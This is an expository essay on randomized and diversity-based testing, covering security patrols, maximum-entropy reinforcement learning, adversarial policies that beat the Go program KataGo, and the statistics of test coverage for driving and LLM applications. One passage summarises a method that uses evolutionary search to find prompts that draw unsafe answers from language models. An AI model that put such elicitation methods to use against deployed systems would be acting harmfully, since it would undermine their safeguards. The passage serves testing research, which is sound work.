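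Evidence that randomization works in the field is much weaker than the mathematics behind it. Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) quotes early results that include the discovery of three firearms and three cars carrying drugs. It also reports no terrorist incidents since the program began, but notes that it is hard to credit the program for this. The airport could easily have gone those few months without an attack anyway. Without comparable figures for the earlier schedules, the finds can't show whether randomizing the checkpoints caught more people.

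### Attackers who watch part of a patrol

A patrol with optimal coverage can still be predictable. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two rangers protect four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon. Solving the game gives the probability that each area should have a ranger at each time. A standard algorithm achieves these probabilities by choosing at random among only three patrol plans.

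A poacher who checks one particular area in the morning can then always find an unprotected area in the afternoon. If a ranger is there, the rangers must be following the only plan that covers that area in the morning, which leaves two known areas unprotected in the afternoon. If no ranger is there, they are following one of the other two plans, both of which leave the same area unprotected in the afternoon. This single observation defeats coverage probabilities that are optimal against a poacher who sees nothing.

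Some leakage is inevitable, because a ranger in one place can't be in another. Xu and colleagues reduce it by choosing the highest-entropy distribution over patrols that achieves the optimal coverage probabilities. The extra randomness therefore doesn't weaken the defense against an attacker who sees nothing. This also avoids the problem with the coin-flipping guard, because solving the game sets how often to cover each place, and maximizing entropy only changes how those choices are combined into patrols.

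Sampling from this distribution requires weighted counting. Xu and colleagues prove that the problem is #P-hard even with two time steps, but give polynomial-time algorithms for a fixed number of patrollers and for air marshals who fly round trips. For one set of 100 flights, a standard algorithm used an average of 53 different schedules, while the maximum-entropy method produced 99,997 in 100,000 samples.

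In simulated patrols, the attacker saw part of the first time step and attacked at the last. Against maximum entropy patrols, even an attacker who watched six of nine areas gained little more than one who saw nothing. A method designed for a specific leak did better in a simpler setting, but only when the defender knew exactly where the leak was. It did worse than maximum entropy if the defender was unsure, or if the attacker tricked the defender into protecting the wrong place. These tests used randomly generated games, so they show how maximum entropy performs against the modeled attacker, not against real poachers. Xu and colleagues reported that a version was being tested for scheduling US air marshals.

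### Robustness from maximum-entropy training

Entropy can also protect an agent when the world differs from its model. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* for agents that maximize expected reward plus the entropy of their actions, the case theta = 1.

One theorem concerns an adversary who knows the agent's policy and alters the rewards within a budget. Finding the policy that does best under the worst alteration is the same problem as maximizing reward plus entropy, provided that rewards are finite and the policy gives every action a nonzero probability.

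In their example, one action has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1. Suppose the adversary's budget is just large enough to include the original rewards. The adversary can then reduce the two rewards by x and y if e^x + e^y is at most 2, so lowering one reward requires raising the other. This gives the following results:

| Policy | Probability of the better action | Expected reward, unaltered | Expected reward, worst case |
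|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the better action | 1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Maximize reward plus entropy | 0.73 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Flip a coin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The worst alteration against the maximum-entropy policy makes both actions worth 1.62, much as the minimax guard makes both sites equally attractive to the thief. But the guard's probabilities come from a particular opponent's options, while the maximum-entropy policy is optimal only for this kind of budget.

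The main theorem concerns changes to how the environment responds to the agent's actions. It has stricter conditions:

- The original reward must always be positive, and the randomness of the environment must have finite entropy.
- The agent must train on a different, more pessimistic reward. This is the logarithm of the original reward divided by the number of steps, plus the entropy of the next state.
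- The altered environment must stay within a budget, which limits how much less likely it makes the transitions that occur in training.

The agent's objective then gives a lower bound on its performance in the worst permitted environment. If the actions are discrete, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy, so the guarantee covers larger changes when the policy is more random. Calculating the pessimistic reward requires a model of the environment, unless the environment is equally random in every state. Eysenbach and Levine stress that the agent is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

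In a simulated task where a robot inserts a peg into a hole, a search algorithm moved the hole to the worst nearby position. The policies from maximum-entropy and standard training both succeeded almost every time after small shifts. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded after shifts of 1.5 and 2 centimeters, and neither succeeded after larger ones. In another task, where the simulator pushed an object off course partway through, only the policy trained with the largest weight on entropy withstood the stronger pushes.

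Adding the same amount of noise everywhere is not enough. In a navigation task, noise helped a standard agent get around a new obstacle but also pushed it into high-cost areas. The maximum-entropy agent moved predictably near those areas and varied its route where there was more room.

The theorem covers few of the changes that a free opponent can make. If an opponent sometimes makes a move in training but never makes it afterward, a transition that occurred in training becomes impossible. The measure of change is then infinite, so it exceeds any finite budget.

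### Adversaries for superhuman Go programs

The most demanding test of an agent is an opponent trained specifically to beat it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained such opponents against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. The opponents won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although they lose to human amateurs. They win mainly by tricking KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

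KataGo loses because it misevaluates a type of position, not because it lacks randomness. Both players in Go see the whole board, so an optimal strategy doesn't need to be random. Choosing randomly among moves based on the same faulty evaluation would probably lose too.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first was already in place, since KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained or adapted adversaries against each defended program. The last column of the table shows how much the program searched before each move. More search makes it stronger.

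| Defense | Adversary's win rate | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the attack, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Examples of the attack, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The two rows for the nine-round defense describe different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, but it won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 search steps. The one that won 42% was the final attacker from the nine rounds, and was trained with 26% as much computing power as the defender.

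The defenses made attacks harder, and defending against any fixed attack took little compute. After nine rounds, the defender beat all the attackers from the earlier rounds. But the new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, with differences that a human could easily handle. One exception tricked KataGo into giving away two stones.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that only faces copies of itself has little reason to explore unfamiliar positions. They name the lack of diversity in training as one of two main gaps. More diversity might still work, since every attacker in their nine rounds used some form of the ring attack. Training attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training defenders, which limited how many they could produce.

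### Entropy and diverse opponents in other games

An agent may have to randomize when it can't see everything its opponent sees, or when both move at once. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always makes the same choice loses every time to an opponent who knows that choice. Self-play has trouble finding the right mixture because each new policy is a response to the last one, so the policies can cycle. Adding an entropy term in training discourages the agent from always making one choice and can help learning converge.

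Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on five games of this kind, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's moves. The games were small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Go, by contrast, a successful adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and failing to find one is weak evidence that exploitability is low.

Across 7,000 training runs, three general-purpose algorithms with entropy terms matched or outperformed the specialized game-playing methods. The methods they outperformed include PSRO, which builds a population of policies by repeatedly training a new one against a mixture of the old ones. These results don't separate the effect of entropy from the other differences between the algorithms. Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of the games were similar, that they tested only one version of PSRO, and that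 longer training might change the ranking.

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) isolates the effect of entropy on an agent trained to play a card game. Without an entropy term, the agent became steadily more deterministic during training. A moderate weight on entropy gave the best results, and a larger one made the agent play worse. The experiment measured playing strength, which may not match how well the agent would resist an opponent trained to exploit it.

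Training against varied opponents had a clearer benefit in a fighting game studied in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When an adversary was trained against each agent, the agent that had learned in single-player mode was easier to exploit than almost all of those trained with two-player methods, such as PSRO. Yet people could beat the agents fairly consistently by staying on the defensive and using well-timed low kicks. PSRO did well here but poorly in most of Rudolph and colleagues' games, so the benefit of training against a population seems to depend on the game and on what it is compared with.

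Self-play can also leave an agent dependent on a habit its partner shares. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), a pair of cooperating agents scored 240 together. One of them scored 4.6 with a new partner that was trained to expose its weaknesses but prevented from sabotaging the game. The agent had learned to expect both players to move around each other clockwise, and it and the new partner blocked each other.

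Having many possible actions doesn't guarantee safety either. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) lets an adversary remove some of an agent's legal moves, mostly in small versions of poker. The adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531, and further training didn't help the agents recover. The paper recommends keeping options open at important decisions the agent reaches often, rather than maximizing the total number of available actions.

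## What a diversity guarantee is worth to a tester

A tester wants to make the system fail at least once, in as few tests as possible. Suppose k of the |I| allowed traces make the system fail, and each does so every time. The chance that a single test finds a failure is then the total probability of those k traces. The tester doesn't know which traces they are, so a useful guarantee has to hold for any set of k traces.

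### Detection chances

If the generator satisfies only a cap rho, it can put most of its probability on traces that pass. There are |I| − k of these, and together they can hold up to rho(|I| − k). The detection chance is therefore at least

max(0, 1 − rho(|I| − k)),

which is usually zero. Take 10^7 allowed traces and a cap of 10^−5. A generator can meet this cap by choosing evenly among 100,000 traces and never producing the other 99%. The cap guarantees some chance of detection only if more than 99% of the traces fail, and a bug like that is easy to find anyway. Tightening the cap doesn't help until the distribution is almost exactly uniform. With 100 failing traces, a cap just 0.001% above the uniform probability already allows the generator to miss them all.

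A cap does limit repeats. With this one, the chance of any repeat in a hundred tests is at most 5%.

A floor lambda is much more useful because it guarantees a detection chance of at least k × lambda. The highest possible floor makes the distribution uniform, and the chance is then k/|I|.

If the tests are independent and each has a detection chance d, then t tests all miss with probability (1 − d)^t, which is at most e^(−dt). To find a failure with confidence 1 − delta, a tester therefore needs about

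ln(1/delta)/d

tests. For 95% confidence, the numerator is about 3. With uniform sampling, 10^7 traces and 100 failures, that makes 300,000 tests. A fuzzer that runs a thousand tests per second needs five minutes for this, while a driving simulator that takes two minutes per run needs more than a year.

Running the traces in random order without repeats would save very little, since it would still take about 295,000 tests. It would save more if only one trace failed, reducing the number of tests from 30 million to 9.5 million.

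### What labels add

With a label floor of 0.3, like the one for the delivery robot's three charging stations, nine tests include any given station with probability at least 1 − 0.7^9, or about 96%. Twelve tests include all three stations with about the same probability. The tests are therefore very likely to find a fault that occurs whenever the robot uses a particular station. The floor doesn't guarantee that they will find a fault that occurs on only a few of the routes through that station, because the generator could pick the same harmless route every time.

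To find the rarer faults, the tester also needs a minimum probability for each trace within a label. Gittis and colleagues give the example of a fuzzer that generates traffic between five machines over the internet protocol TCP. One label covers traffic in which every connection closes cleanly, and the other covers failures and timeouts. A connection can fail in many more ways than it can close cleanly, so a uniform generator would rarely test traffic with the first label.

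Suppose 10,000 of the 10^7 traces are clean, and 100 traces trigger a bug. The table gives the lowest possible chance of detecting the bug under several guarantees.

| Guarantee | Where the 100 failures are | Detection chance per test | Tests for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 10^−5 | Anywhere | 0 | No number is enough |
| Uniform | Anywhere | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Floor at half the uniform probability | Anywhere | 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
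| Label floor of 0.3 only | Anywhere | 0 | No number is enough |
| Label floor of 0.3, even within labels | Clean traces | 1 in 333 | 1,000 |
| Label floor of 0.3, even within labels | Other traces | 1 in 333,000 | 1,000,000 |

Compared with uniform sampling, using the labels takes 300 times fewer samples to find the bug if it is in the small class, and about 3 times as many if it isn't. That is a good tradeoff for a tester who has no idea where the bug is.

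All of these numbers apply only when a failing trace fails every time it is run and the monitor notices every failure. If the monitor notices only half of the failures, or if a failing trace fails only half the time, each test is half as likely to detect a failure and the tester needs twice as many tests.

### What a run without failures shows

If a system fails 1% of the time, it passes 300 independent tests in a row with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. After 300 clean tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.

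This bound doesn't depend on diversity. The tests only have to be independent draws from one distribution, and a generator that produces the same scene every time meets that condition. After 300 passes, its user would have the same bound on the failure rate, but only for that scene.

The tester also must choose the number of tests beforehand. If someone runs up to ten batches of 300 tests and reports the first with no failures, a system that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of producing such a batch within the ten. Vin and colleagues fix the number of tests in ScenicProver to avoid problems of this kind. They calculate their bounds with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which also handles runs with some failures.

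Proofs can save a lot of testing. In one braking example, 15 minutes of testing combined with the sensor guarantees gave a stronger bound than eight hours of testing the whole system.

The failure rate in real use can be much higher than the rate in testing. Chen, Kuo and Liu note in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers measuring reliability draw tests from an operational profile, which describes how people use the software, while those looking for bugs often draw them uniformly. Suppose a car fails whenever the sun is low and straight ahead, which happens in 0.1% of test scenes but 5% of real driving situations. The car has a 74% chance of passing 300 random tests.

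A floor on the test probabilities limits how far the failure rate in real use can exceed the rate in testing. If no trace is more than w times as likely in real use as in testing, the failure rate in real use is at most w times the rate in testing. When every trace has a test probability of at least lambda and a real-use probability of at most q, w is at most q/lambda. With uniform tests over 10^7 traces and q = 10^−5, w is 100. Then 300 tests without a failure give no useful bound on the failure rate in real use, but 30,000 give a bound of 1%. A cap on the test probabilities doesn't limit w, because the generator may never produce a trace that is common in real use.

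### Whether varied tests find more faults

The calculations so far allow the failures to be anywhere. In practice failures often cluster, and a tester might do better than the worst case by spreading tests out, though the evidence for this is mixed.

In *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) ran over a million tests on 18 combinations of language models and applications, including in-car assistants. Each test starts as a list of features, such as the topic, the politeness and the number of misspellings, and a language model turns the list into a request. An evolutionary search recombines the requests that came closest to causing a failure. The diversified version also rewards requests that are unlike those that have already caused failures, and regularly replaces passing tests with new ones.

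The table shows the results for questions that try to elicit unsafe answers. The failure counts are averages over six models.

| Method | Failures found | Coverage of failure types |
|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 207 | 50% |
| Diversified search | 115 | 60% |
| Random sampling | 77 | 65% |

Across all five applications, the better of two diversified versions covered 78% of failure types on average, the same as random sampling. It also found more failures than random sampling in most of the 18 combinations. So diversification restored the variety that the search had lost in finding more failures, but didn't increase it beyond that of random sampling. Some of the failures may not be real, because a language model graded the answers. Its agreement with human judgments, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for the safety questions and 0.71 for navigation.

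Humeniuk and colleagues got a similar result with driving software. They compared a genetic algorithm with random search for choosing new starting conditions for their adversarial car. The genetic algorithm found slightly more patterns of failure, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Diversity seems to help with faults that nobody anticipated. *FaultLens* (2026) picks small test suites for automatically generated programs, based on the faults that each test has caught before. In its experiment, it left out one family of faults while choosing the tests, then measured how well 32 tests covered that family. Choosing only by past success gave 84.6% coverage on average, and adding a diversity term raised it to 94.9%. The diverse suite covered each of the eleven families at least as well. The paper still recommends adding faults from real incidents, because diversity can't replace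 them.

The way a tester measures the difference between tests matters a great deal. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) studied adaptive random testing, which draws several candidates at random and runs the one farthest from the tests already run. They applied it to 46 prompt templates, each with a pool of inputs and known correct answers. They scored each test order by how early the failures turned up, and a random order scores about 50.

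A distance based on how well two texts compress together raised the score by 7% on average, a statistically significant gain. Two other distances, one based on pairs of adjacent characters or words and the other on sentence meaning, gave scores that did not differ significantly from those of random order. The compression distance was unreliable on individual tasks, raising the score from 48 to 83 on one about following directions but lowering it from 50 to 36 on one about logical deduction.

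Yoon and colleagues got slightly better results when they kept new tests away only from inputs that had passed. This lets the method pick several similar failures, which makes the test suite less varied but can help a developer see what is going wrong. Part of the disagreement about diversity comes from confusing the goal of finding more failures with that of finding more kinds of failure.

Two other results from 2025 are harder to interpret. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports 134% more diverse violations in the driving software Baidu Apollo. Its method ignores differences that don't affect the tested car, such as a vehicle in the opposite lane. The size of the gain depends on how one counts distinct violations. In *Empirically Evaluating the Use of Bytecode for Diversity-Based Test Case Prioritisation*, Elgendy, Hierons and McMinn (2025) found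 that ordering tests by differences in their compiled code improved fault detection by 2.3% to 7.8% over ordering them by differences in their source text. This compares two kinds of diversity, so it doesn't show how much either improves on random order.

### The cost of choosing varied tests

The number of tests also leaves out the time it takes to choose them. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, tried the method on 3,727 programs with artificial faults, running almost ten trillion tests. For a fixed number of tests, it was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure, and it was extremely slow because it has to compute many distances. On a small program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

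One of the studies they criticized, from computer scientist Bertrand Meyer's group, had found that a version for object-oriented programs usually needed far fewer tests but took 1.6 times as long to find the first fault. In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) agrees that time is what matters but objects to artificial faults. He argues that inserting faults automatically tends to produce the equivalent of typing errors, whereas the interesting faults come from mistakes in a programmer's reasoning.

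The objection about time is strongest when tests are fast. Yoon and colleagues needed 67 seconds to choose 500 inputs out of 1,000 with the compression distance. That is little time compared with running a language model several times on each input, or with running a driving simulation that takes minutes. But if a program runs in a millisecond, a tester could run tens of thousands of random tests in those 67 seconds.

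Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, work out where the balance lies. They divide a program's inputs into classes, where the inputs in a class either all reveal the same error or all reveal none. An ideal systematic tester tries each class exactly once but spends time on analysis to find the classes. A random tester skips the analysis and tries some classes repeatedly. To cover a share x of all inputs sooner than the random tester, the systematic tester must take less than

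1/(e × x × (1 − x))

times as long per test, where e is about 2.72. For x = 0.9 this is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For x = 0.99 the limit is 37 times as long, because random testing is slow to find the last few classes.

These limits overstate how slow systematic testing can be. If all classes are the same size, random testing needs about 2.3 tests per class to reach 90% and systematic testing needs 0.9, so the true limit is only 2.6 times the duration of a random test. In Böhme and Paul's simulations, systematic testing also usually had to be faster than their formula requires, except on programs with a few huge classes and very many tiny ones, where it could be slower. They recommend starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when those would find more new classes per second.

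Labels can help when classes differ in size. If each class has its own label and all labels are equally likely, a random generator reaches 90% of the labels in about 2.3 tests per label, even if one class is a million times larger than another. But the tester has to know the classes to label them, and the model assumes that nobody knows in advance which classes reveal errors.

### Coverage measures

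A coverage measure lets testers judge a set of tests without knowing where the faults are. For ordinary code, it might be the share of statements that the tests execute. A neural network executes nearly the same operations on every input, so researchers have looked for substitutes, such as the share of its neurons that at least one test activates.

Neural coverage, a recent measure, is based on how much neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 reduces the variance to 62.5, although the larger suite can't be worse at finding faults.

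The designers of neural coverage avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The final value is 62.5 if the tests with outputs of 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

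Kim and colleagues also question a test that the designers used to validate the measure. The designers assumed that 10,000 real images are more diverse than 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images, so a good measure should give the real images a higher score. But the network may react very differently to copies that look the same to a person. Kim and colleagues add that a suite of unusual cases can find many faults and still have low coverage, because it leaves out the ordinary ones.

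Other studies have also found problems with measures based on neurons. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes evidence that the earlier measures don't combine good error detection with sensitivity to diversity. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) cites a study of image classifiers in which a measure of the inputs' spread detected faults better than coverage of the network's internals and took less computing time.

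For driving tests, coverage usually refers to features of the scenario. *WM-Cov* (2026) measures the share of each feature's possible values that appear in the tests, and the share of possible pairs of values that appear for selected features. Pairs are much harder to cover. With four kinds of weather and five maneuvers, five tests can include every value of both features, but only 5 of the 20 pairs. If the two kinds of coverage have equal weight, these tests score 62.5% despite missing three quarters of the pairs.

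Researchers don't agree on how to measure diversity. According to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), some studies use neuron coverage, while others use the number of types of failure, variation in speeds and distances, or how closely the scenarios match real data. Judging whether the evidence is comprehensive enough also remains an important gap for companies, according to *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), for which Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed one expert at each of nine companies that develop or test automated driving. The sample was small, and the researchers already knew or had worked with seven of the nine, but it included several large car manufacturers.

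### The model and the world

The most serious objection to all these guarantees is that they are proved for a model and a written specification, and the failures that matter may lie outside both. A trace that the hard constraint excludes has probability zero, so no number of tests will produce it. A fuzzer that generates only valid TCP traffic never tests how a program handles malformed packets. Gittis and colleagues note that a tester may want such packets too, and suggest either loosening the constraint to allow certain deviations or randomly changing valid traces afterward.

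Handwritten tests have the same limitation, and usually nobody has written down what they leave out. With a formal specification, a tester can at least measure how much is left out, because the automaton that helps generate new traces can just as easily check recorded ones. If the specification accepts all 300 randomly chosen records of real use, it excludes less than 1% of what happens in practice, with 95% confidence. This works only if the records include the details that the specification refers to.

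The tester can then put the different sources of doubt together. The failure rate in real use is at most

u + w × p + m,

where u is the share of real situations that the specification excludes, p is the failure rate in testing, and w is the largest ratio between a trace's probability in real use and in testing. The last term, m, is the share of real situations in which the system would pass the simulated test but fail in reality. If u and p are both at most 1% and w is 2, the first two terms add up to 3%. When each of the three estimates has 95% confidence, the total has at least 85%.

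The guarantees in this field help with p and w but not with m, which may well be the largest term. When Fremont and colleagues repeated simulated driving tests on a track, 1 of the 15 runs that should have been safe was not. Those runs weren't a random sample of real driving, but even if they had been, the result would be compatible with an m of up to 28% at 95% confidence, and running more simulations wouldn't change this figure.

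Song and colleagues' interviewees also move tests into simulation where they can, but still rely on physical tests for hardware, sensors and communication delays. Showing that m is below 5% would take about 60 track runs without a mismatch, in situations drawn at random from real use. Fremont and colleagues needed 10 to 15 minutes per run, so 60 runs would take 10 to 15 hours, not counting the time to set up each new situation.
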